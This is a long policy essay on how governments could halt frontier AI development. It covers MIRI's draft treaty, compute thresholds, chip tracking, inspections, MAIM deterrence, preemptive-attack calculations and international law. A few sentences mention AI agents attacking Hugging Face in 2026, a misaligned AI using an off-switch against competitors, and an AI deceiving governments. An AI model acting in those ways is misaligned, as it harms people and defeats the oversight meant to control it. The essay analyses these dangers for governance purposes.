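Vermeer's warning about acting alone suggests that governments should agree in advance on how they would jointly stop dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the off-switch now and decide later whether to use it. Their team at MIRI has drafted an international agreement detailed enough to show who could stop which activities and where the plan might fail.

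### Building the off-switch before deciding to use it

Barnett and Scher accept that most of the world doesn't share their view that a halt is necessary, so they mainly ask governments to begin the years of preparation needed to keep that option open.

The off-switch could have several levels, which differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers. Governments might first deal with an immediate danger, then pause frontier development for months or years while they prepare a moratorium lasting years or decades. MIRI suggests that the United States could pause alone if no foreign project yet posed a threat, and use its pause as leverage for a global one.

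A pause by one country would not last long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the leading Chinese company might take about six months to catch up with American developers that had stopped. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country's developers would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they are why the team wants a worldwide agreement.

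Some advocates of a halt think preserving the option to halt later is too timid. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, advises against it on the grounds that the situation is already out of control and may not become clearer in time. This is a fair worry about any off-switch that can't be used until states agree. But a government that refuses to halt today might still agree to count its AI chips, and it would need that count to halt effectively later.

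Barnett and Scher leave much of the design open, including who would control the switch and how many false alarms would be tolerable. They think the hardest part will be persuading the people in power to build it.

### What a halt needs

In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated how ready the technology was for 35 measures that could support a halt. They rated 15 "high" (no technical obstacle remains), 12 "medium" (real-world use would take significant effort) and eight "low" (no working prototype exists).

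| Need | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Track shipments; inspect and monitor data centres | Gather chips in declared data centres | Track location through secure hardware |
| Control chip production | Spot new fabs; verify that a fab has closed | Restrict equipment and materials; inspect working fabs | Check that new chips contain the required controls |
| Control how chips are used | Set compute thresholds; apply controls at data centres | Set capability thresholds; decide which data centres to monitor; build inference-only chips | Apply controls through chips or software; restrict home computers |
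| Monitor developers | Capability reports; outside evaluations; spies; whistleblowers | Safety inspections; in-house auditors | Automated auditors |
| Limit the spread of models | Restrict open releases; structured access | Protect weights and research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware, or that nobody can retrain |
| Restrict research | Track key researchers; instruct AI models not to help | Define banned research; monitor researchers' work | None |

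The ratings cover technology but not politics. Tracking key researchers, for example, needs no new technology, but many of them would object strongly. Several low-rated measures would replace inspectors with devices, so governments could begin without the devices if they accepted more inspectors in more data centres. Barnett and colleagues want international chip tracking to start soon because it gets harder as chips spread.

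### Limits on training and research

The draft agreement sorts training runs by the amount of computing they use.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The country reports the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
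| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs that use at least a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4. Companies could keep running the large models they already have but could not train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, which required them to scrap dozens of warships.

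A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker as training methods improve. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10²² FLOP could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run after a little over four years, because 3⁴·² is about 100. A developer could then build an equally capable model without telling anyone.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Each country would set up an agency to enforce the rules, and inspectors could interview researchers and check where they work. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff,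 which would make the task manageable. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a researcher can work out a better method without a data centre. I expect this to be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce in a free country.

The draft also leaves a gap by letting existing models keep running. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, those models did not seem capable enough to do much harm or greatly speed up AI research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, so a cap on new training would not have stopped them. A treaty signed now would probably also need to limit the use of the most capable models, which the team accepts would take more invasive measures.

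### Finding the chips

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each country would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Private owners could keep their chips, though they might have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

If inspectors could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Remote monitoring isn't yet secure enough to rely on, so a shortage of inspectors could leave many chips idle when the agreement began.

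Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A larger hidden cluster could break the ban proportionally sooner.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | Starting to become quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
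| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A secret site of 1,000 chips could finish a banned run before anyone noticed. With 2025 methods, the resulting model would be weaker than those already in wide use, and the site would need about eight months to match GPT-4's training. The low limit gives inspectors some time to find a violation, but that time would shrink each year as training methods improved.

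The agreement would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations need not prevent inspections there. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for its chip factories.

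### Who could order a stop?

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would employ the specialists, and the council would appoint the body's Director-General.

The technical body could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. In an emergency, the Director-General could also tighten the compute thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

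However, each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this would let the United States and China each cancel a pause on its own runs. Each country would have more power before a run began, because a monitored run would need approval from both countries' inspectors to start, but the most alarming discovery might come halfway through. The agreement would be safer if either country could suspend any monitored run for a few days while both examined the evidence.

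Inspections have the same weakness. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But that approval would have to be unanimous, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The two countries could still use satellites and spies to check on each other, and a blocked inspection would look suspicious. Removing the suspected country's vote would be better, if both would agree to it.

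An earlier version, Article III of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with an executive council elected by all member states, giving smaller countries a real say. The later draft drops this so that fewer governments have to agree before anything can change.

### Violators and countries outside the agreement

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

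Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. A state that used force would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians where practical, and seize no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

The draft agreement requires a unanimous council vote to inspect a suspicious building, but any member with credible evidence could bomb it without a vote. The council would review the attack afterwards. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write down the limits. That is reasonable, but the draft still puts the weakest check on the most destructive measure. A separate problem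 is whether international law would permit such an attack without the Security Council's approval.

Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a shared threat. That description explains the design better than a comparison with a neutral inspectorate would.

Countries that stayed outside could expect members to refuse them AI chips and the machines to make them. They would also need permission to buy ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including many of those in phones and cars. Few countries could easily accept these restrictions, so the pressure to join would be strong.

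A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build a forbidden system would be unlikely to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### Other plans for a halt

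The idea of a worldwide limit on training predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on training that uses more than a set amount of computing, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Later plans differ mainly in who has to prove what before a project stops.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International agreements on AI safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would let developers exceed a compute threshold under strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if its audits found unacceptable risk. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Barnett and colleagues summarise it as requiring developers to hold licences above certain compute thresholds and justify the safety of their systems, and as banning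 some abilities, such as self-improvement. The Compute Pause Button of Al Ramiah and colleagues relies more on limits built into chips and control of the chip supply.

| Proposal | Who decides | What stops a project |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States, China and a technical body | Crossing a compute limit, or worrying signs during a monitored run |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | An audit that finds unacceptable risk |
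| *A Narrow Path* | Licensing authorities, under national laws and a treaty | No licence, no adequate safety case, or a banned ability |
| Compute Pause Button | Whoever sets the limits and issues the licences | Reaching a limit on computing |

The conditional treaty would interfere least with harmless projects, but it depends on auditors finding the danger, so it is the most likely to allow a dangerous project. *A Narrow Path* would instead require the developer to show that its project is safe, which is safer as long as the regulator is willing to refuse. A fixed compute limit depends less on anyone's judgement, but it has the drawbacks of any compute threshold.

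### The Security Council, an agency or a coalition

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to international peace. The council's orders bind every UN member, including countries that never signed an AI treaty. This gives it the strongest formal authority, but a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The council might act against a small country's secret project, but it could not stop an American or Chinese one without that government's consent.

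An agency could do the inspecting. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals on equipment and material, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has overseen the destruction of most of the 97 production sites that countries declared. These agencies show that rivals will let foreign inspectors into sensitive places. But neither agency has troops or the power to impose sanctions by itself. When a country refuses to comply, they report it to governments and the Security Council, where permanent members can again veto any action.

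A coalition of willing states could move faster, and it might need only the few governments that control the chip supply. But its decisions would not bind other states, which might see it as a cartel protecting its members' lead. The best arrangement is probably for an agency to gather evidence that many countries trust and for a coalition to agree beforehand how its members will respond to it. The Security Council could then add its authority if no permanent member objected.

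### An illustration: how many states should have to agree?

A quorum is the number of parties that must agree before an action is taken. Suppose nine states vote on a worldwide stop. If the stop is justified, each state backs it with probability 0.6. If the alarm is false, each wrongly backs it with probability 0.1. The states decide independently, and all the figures are invented. If each of *n* states votes yes with probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* yes votes is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *n*, of

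C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* states out of *n*.

| Rule | A justified stop goes ahead | A mistaken stop goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine | Over 99.9% | 61% |
| Three of nine | 97% | 5% |
| Five of nine | 73% | 0.09% |
| Two veto-holders must both agree | 36% | 1% |
| Five veto-holders must all agree | 8% | 0.001% |

If any one state can stop everyone, mistakes and abuse become likely. Giving five states a veto almost eliminates mistaken stops, but it also blocks more than nine in ten justified ones. Deciding by simple majority leads to far fewer errors of both kinds than MIRI's two-member council, but a majority that outvoted the United States or China would have trouble enforcing its decision.

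Real votes are not independent. Allies follow one another, and several governments may rely on the same intelligence report. In the extreme case where all nine copy a single judgement, every rule lets a justified stop go ahead 60% of the time and a mistaken one 10% of the time. A majority rule would then allow over 100 times as many mistaken stops as the table shows. A capable AI system could also try to deceive all the governments at once. And a state voting on its own project may almost never vote yes, so giving that state a veto is far worse than the 0.6 figure would indicate.

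Governments could improve on any single voting threshold by requiring more votes for a longer stop. Suppose three of the nine states could impose a 30-day stop and five could extend it. If no state changed its mind, a justified stop would begin 97% of the time, while a mistaken one would begin 5% of the time and continue past 30 days 0.09% of the time. The 30 days would also give hesitant governments time to see the evidence. The Director-General's emergency power in MIRI's draft follows similar logic, though it applies to thresholds and research limits.

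### Abuse, capture and concentrated power

A government could support a stop because it is losing the race, or use inspections to steal secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. China might instead object that the plan favors America, since American companies could keep running the large models they had already trained while nobody else could legally build an equal.

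The people running the system could also lose their independence. Under the draft, the United States and China would choose the Director-General, could remove them, and would fund the regular budget. Many inspectors would probably have to come from AI companies, because few other people have the skills. Publishing the reasons for each order and paying for the technical body several years in advance would help protect their independence.

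Barnett and Scher also worry that hackers could trigger the off-switch, or that a misaligned AI system might use it to shut down its competitors. Such attacks would be harder if several states shared the authority to use the switch.

The broadest objection is that the infrastructure would concentrate power even if nobody attacked it. An authority that knows where every large group of chips is, who works on AI and what they are training could suppress political opponents as well as dangerous projects. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of their plan, but argue that the present course is worse. If a private company built a controllable superintelligence, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also think shared control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse.

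That reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting real surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. That reader has much stronger reason to support registering large data centres than monitoring researchers' jobs. Governments could build the registry first and add the research controls only after deciding on a halt.

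### When would a halt end?

The draft gives no date for lifting the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift them once AI researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Development might then resume in one project under worldwide monitoring. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

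These conditions are sensible but vague. Some researchers will always say the methods are unproven, so a halt that lasts until they all agree might never end. The draft also requires the council's consensus for major changes, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force indefinitely. A conference of all members would review the agreement every three years but could only advise.

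The terms for restarting should depend on what governments stopped. For a single paused run, the technical body could specify which test the model failed and what result would allow training to continue. For a worldwide halt, governments could raise the compute limit in small steps and test the new models at each step before raising it again, so that they could stop before a mistake became too large to contain. A fixed end date would be riskier, because developers could stockpile chips and wait.

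### Where diplomacy stands

MIRI expects that governments would adopt its agreement in stages. It suggests that the United States and China start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They could then open secure channels between officials, warn each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together, before negotiating binding limits.

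The United States and China have taken a step in that direction. After a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. An incident channel could help officials work out who was running an AI agent that was attacking a hospital, but it doesn't give either country the power to stop the other's projects.

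Two days before that announcement, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, AP reported. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed evaluators inside AI companies, also called for companies to coordinate on the speed of development and for global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reported that Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

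Even slowing development, a much milder goal than MIRI's halt, has powerful opponents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Trump vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, AP reported. Under MIRI's draft, his opposition alone could block any new council decision.

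## Action by one state against another state's AI project

A government that fears a rival's AI project and can't get an agreement to limit it may try to stop the project by sabotage or force. It would not need the developer's cooperation, a court order or anyone's vote. But it might start a war with a nuclear power, and past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that it would often gain only a delay. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to make the threat of sabotage reliable enough that states seldom have to carry it out.

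### The case for MAIM

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. MAIM is one part of their plan, which also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and keep the United States competitive.

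Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one country comes close to building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals will disable the project before it is finished. The rivals would be in danger whether or not the country kept control of the system. If it kept control, it could design weapons that they can't counter, and might even disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control, the system could threaten everyone.

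They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. A country that started one slightly ahead of its rivals might gain a lead that nobody could close.

The rivals' response would escalate in steps:

1. spying on the project;
2. covert sabotage, which quietly spoils training runs;
3. open cyberattacks;
4. physical attacks on data centres;
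5. wider hostilities, including attacks on things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss this ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also want data centres to be far from cities and open to inspection by rivals, and they raise the possibility of joint off-switches. They don't want states to protect their AI projects too well, because a project that nobody can sabotage looks like a bid for dominance.

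MAIM's name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to strike before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Since the aim is only to disrupt the project, the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

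### Can a rival's progress be seen, and where is the red line?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The most important are that the rival's progress is visible, that the red line is clear, that sabotage would delay the project long enough to matter, and that the threat is believable.

States have difficulty judging a rival's AI progress because AI is hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A foreign spy also has to rely on the developers' own guesses about what their next model will do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that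 observing a rival's progress is harder than the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal assumes.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to accept them under the threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular. A state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but under MAIM it gets inspections by threatening to attack a rival that crosses the line. The state could instead threaten something else, such as the rival's ordinary industry, but that would be blackmail on a much larger scale.

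The suggested red line is an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated research. MIRI objects that this is almost the last possible moment to act. It also expects "salami slicing", where a country automates its research a little at a time and no single step seems worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think the amount of AI engineering done by coding agents may already show the early stages of this process. If so, governments have already let the first steps pass without responding.

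Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold.

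Vagueness works in that example because a national blackout is unmistakable. When a laboratory goes from automating 60% of its research to 70%, there is no such event, and outsiders may not learn of the change for months. Vagueness can make a rival more cautious in general, but it does little to help the attacking state decide when to act or convince others that it was right to act.

### Would sabotage work, and would anyone believe the threat?

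If somebody corrupts a training run, the developer can resume it from the last good copy. Damaging the hardware has more lasting effects, but an attack has to reach most of it to cause a long delay. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If a worm disabled 11% of the chips at the start of a 100-day training run, the run would take about 112 days on the remaining chips.

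In two sets of war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. These results are weak evidence, because a game's designers decide how well sabotage works in it.

Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND paper, that a physical attack would probably have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets. He thinks neither the United States nor China could do that in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. A country that won the race to superintelligence before being attacked could also prevent the attack.

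Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because it slows the rival and forces it to spend money on protection. A rival that ignores every warning also shows its intentions, and others can then respond more severely. They also say that today's leading data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

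Both sides have a point, but about different goals. Covert sabotage might give a state six extra months to negotiate. To be certain that its rival will never build superintelligence, a state probably has to threaten much more than the rival's AI project. MIRI describes this as a move from denial, which makes the forbidden act fail, to punishment, which makes the offender regret it. Threats of punishment are generally more dangerous, and they would be weakest against a government that thinks winning would make it permanently safe.

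Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) will depend entirely on the threat of missiles.

### An illustration: when would a state attack first?

A state deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project can weigh the loss *L* it would suffer if the project succeeded against the direct cost *C* of the attack and the damage *R* from any retaliation. The project would succeed with probability *p* if left alone, an attack would prevent this with probability *s*, and the rival would retaliate with probability *r*.

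Doing nothing has an expected loss of *pL*. Attacking costs *C* + *rR*, and the project may still succeed afterwards, so the state gains from attacking only if

*pL* > *C* + *rR* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, which simplifies to *psL* > *C* + *rR*.

In an invented example, the rival project's success would mean a loss of 1,000 for the state. An attack works half the time, costs 10, and carries a 30% chance of retaliation that does 400 of damage, so its expected cost is 10 + 0.3 × 400 = 130. If the state gives the project a 20% chance of success, the expected benefit of attacking is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100, and it should hold back. At 30% the benefit is 150, and it should attack. The break-even probability is 26%, so one alarming intelligence report could be enough to change the decision.

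Now suppose the state is sure the project will succeed but doesn't know when. It can attack today, at an expected loss of 130 + 500 = 630, or negotiate for six months and attack if the talks fail. The talks have a 10% chance of removing the danger completely.

| What the state believes | Expected loss: attack now | Expected loss: negotiate first |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will finish in exactly a year | 630 | 567 |
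| The rival is equally likely to finish at any time in the next two years | 630 | 675 |

The average date is the same in both rows, but in the second row there is a 25% chance that the rival will finish during the talks, when it will be too late to attack. That makes an immediate attack the better choice, because the break-even chance of being too late is about 15%. If the talks had a 30% chance of success instead of 10%, the break-even chance would be about 34%, so a realistic prospect of a deal makes a state much more willing to wait.

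A state has reason to delay action against a rival's AI project if it is unsure whether the project will work, but reason to act sooner if it is unsure when it will work. A secretive rival creates both kinds of doubt. It could make itself safer from such action by publishing its schedule, provided other states believed the schedule.

Protecting chips also affects the timing of an attack, because the incentive to attack is strongest while the protection is being put in place. Suppose the rival is moving its chips into hardened buildings, which will cut an attack's chance of success from 50% to 25% within six months. In that case, negotiating first has an expected loss of 792 even if the finishing date is certain, so the state should attack before the move. Once the chips are inside, the break-even probability doubles to 52%, and an attack is much less tempting.

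### Why the nuclear comparison breaks down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar calculation to compare a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. In the nuclear case, a state should strike first only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the probability of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage if that fails and *I* is the cost of acting. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, a first strike that works 90% of the time needs a prize of about 122. One that works 10% of the time needs a prize of 9,100. Each side can protect itself by making sure that some of its weapons would survive, and a state that waits is safe.

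In the AGI race, the model assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate. Waiting is then dangerous in itself.

But the loser might still have nuclear weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, even if the attacker had help from superintelligence. If he is right, falling behind would be bad but survivable. In the earlier example, reducing the loss from 1,000 to 300 raises the break-even probability from 26% to 87%.

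Leaders' beliefs about the advantage advanced AI would bring matter as much as the truth. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from their work that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become may make war more likely, but that not telling them seems crazy. Experts can at least avoid claiming more certainty about a "decisive" advantage than they have.

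### How likely is an attack?

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead in developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) and asks whether China would intervene. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States reaches ASI alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

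Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But his second step already requires such a delay, so on his figures the chance of attacks that cause one is 42%. The 25% is the chance that these attacks happen and the United States then backs down. The other 17% is the chance that China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down, which is how MAIM would be most likely to lead to a major war.

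These are one researcher's guesses, and he gives reasons for them. China might attack because it doesn't trust the United States to keep a promise of restraint once it is dominant. It might hold back because it fears escalation or expects to catch up by copying. Many influential people in China also doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so the government might not see a threat until it is too late to act. Russia may have more reason to attack, because it can't compete in AI as China can.

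Wildeford is more sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Delaney doubted whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two countries seemed to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could be enough if a recursion had begun.

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They therefore advised the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, an American policy of openly threatening Chinese data centres could start the race it was meant to prevent.

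### Making an attack pointless

Some RAND researchers would rather remove the incentive for a surprise attack than set rules for when one is allowed. One of them, Mazarr, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China publicly promise not to attack each other's AI projects, invest in intelligence about those projects, keep up in AI, and prepare their societies for attacks and accidents. They would also disperse and protect their data centres.

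In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to make America's AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. An enemy would gain less from attacking an industry that could survive the attack.

MAIM's supporters want data centres to stay vulnerable, while Mazarr wants them protected. The illustration suggests why both positions make sense. Two rivals have less reason to attack each other when both projects are well protected than when both are exposed, but one might attack while the other is still building its defences. They could reduce that danger by protecting their sites gradually and at the same rate.

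Protection helps a government resist a foreign attack, but it would also help that government continue a reckless project that everyone else wanted stopped, a serious drawback that Mazarr partly overlooks. This drawback is easy to accept if superintelligence is decades away or arrives as gradually as Mazarr expects. But if one project could cause a global catastrophe within a year, other countries would want some way to interfere with it.

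### What international law permits

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A standing policy of bombing AI projects could therefore violate the Charter even before any attack.

The main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many states and lawyers think a country may also act against an imminent attack. They often cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means,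 and no moment for deliberation".

A training run that may produce a dangerous system next spring falls far short of that test. Some governments take a broader view, under which a state may use its last realistic chance to prevent an attack. Even then, somebody must intend to launch an attack, and a company about to lose control of its model may be very dangerous without planning to attack anyone.

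Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other countries could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the stakes. That could happen, but under current law, building a powerful weapon is not an armed attack. If it became one, any country that feared a neighbour's weapons programme would have a new excuse for war.

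Two other legal doctrines cover milder action. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. States generally accept much of the articles' content.

A *countermeasure* is an act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that would be unlawful if it weren't a response to another state's unlawful act. It must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible, and it can't involve force. Temporarily disconnecting a data centre therefore fits these conditions better than ruining its chips. Training a powerful AI model generally breaks no international rule, so other states usually have no grounds for a countermeasure against it. A state normally needs no such grounds to refuse to sell chips to a rival.

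*Necessity* excuses an unlawful act when the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. It can apply even if the other state has done nothing wrong, so it suits an AI accident better than self-defence does. But it can't excuse aggression or an act that seriously damages another state's essential interests, and a state that helped create the danger can't invoke it. The United States or China would therefore have trouble claiming necessity if the danger came from an AI race it had taken part in.

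Cyber operations are harder to classify. The *Tallinn Manual*, written by experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre, classifies them by comparing their scale and effects with those of ordinary force. It isn't binding, but governments and lawyers use it widely.

| Action against an AI project | Probable legal position without a treaty or Security Council approval |
|---|---|
| Spying on it | No general ban in international law, though usually a crime in the target country |
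| Secretly corrupting a training run | Probably unlawful, but states disagree about which rule it breaks and whether it is force |
| Destroying equipment through a cyberattack | Probably a use of force |
| Bombing a data centre | A use of force, lawful only in self-defence |

The law is least clear on covert sabotage, the method states would probably try first. A corrupted training run could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars without physically damaging any equipment.

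### Osirak, Stuxnet and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France was helping Iraq build near Baghdad. Israel attacked before the reactor started operating, partly because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. Israel claimed self-defence, but twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The resolution imposed no sanctions.

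The raid stopped Iraq from using the reactor, but Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered the programme's full size only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or strengthened Saddam Hussein's determination to build one. An AI project could respond in the same way, by moving from a large data centre visible by satellite to several smaller, hidden ones.

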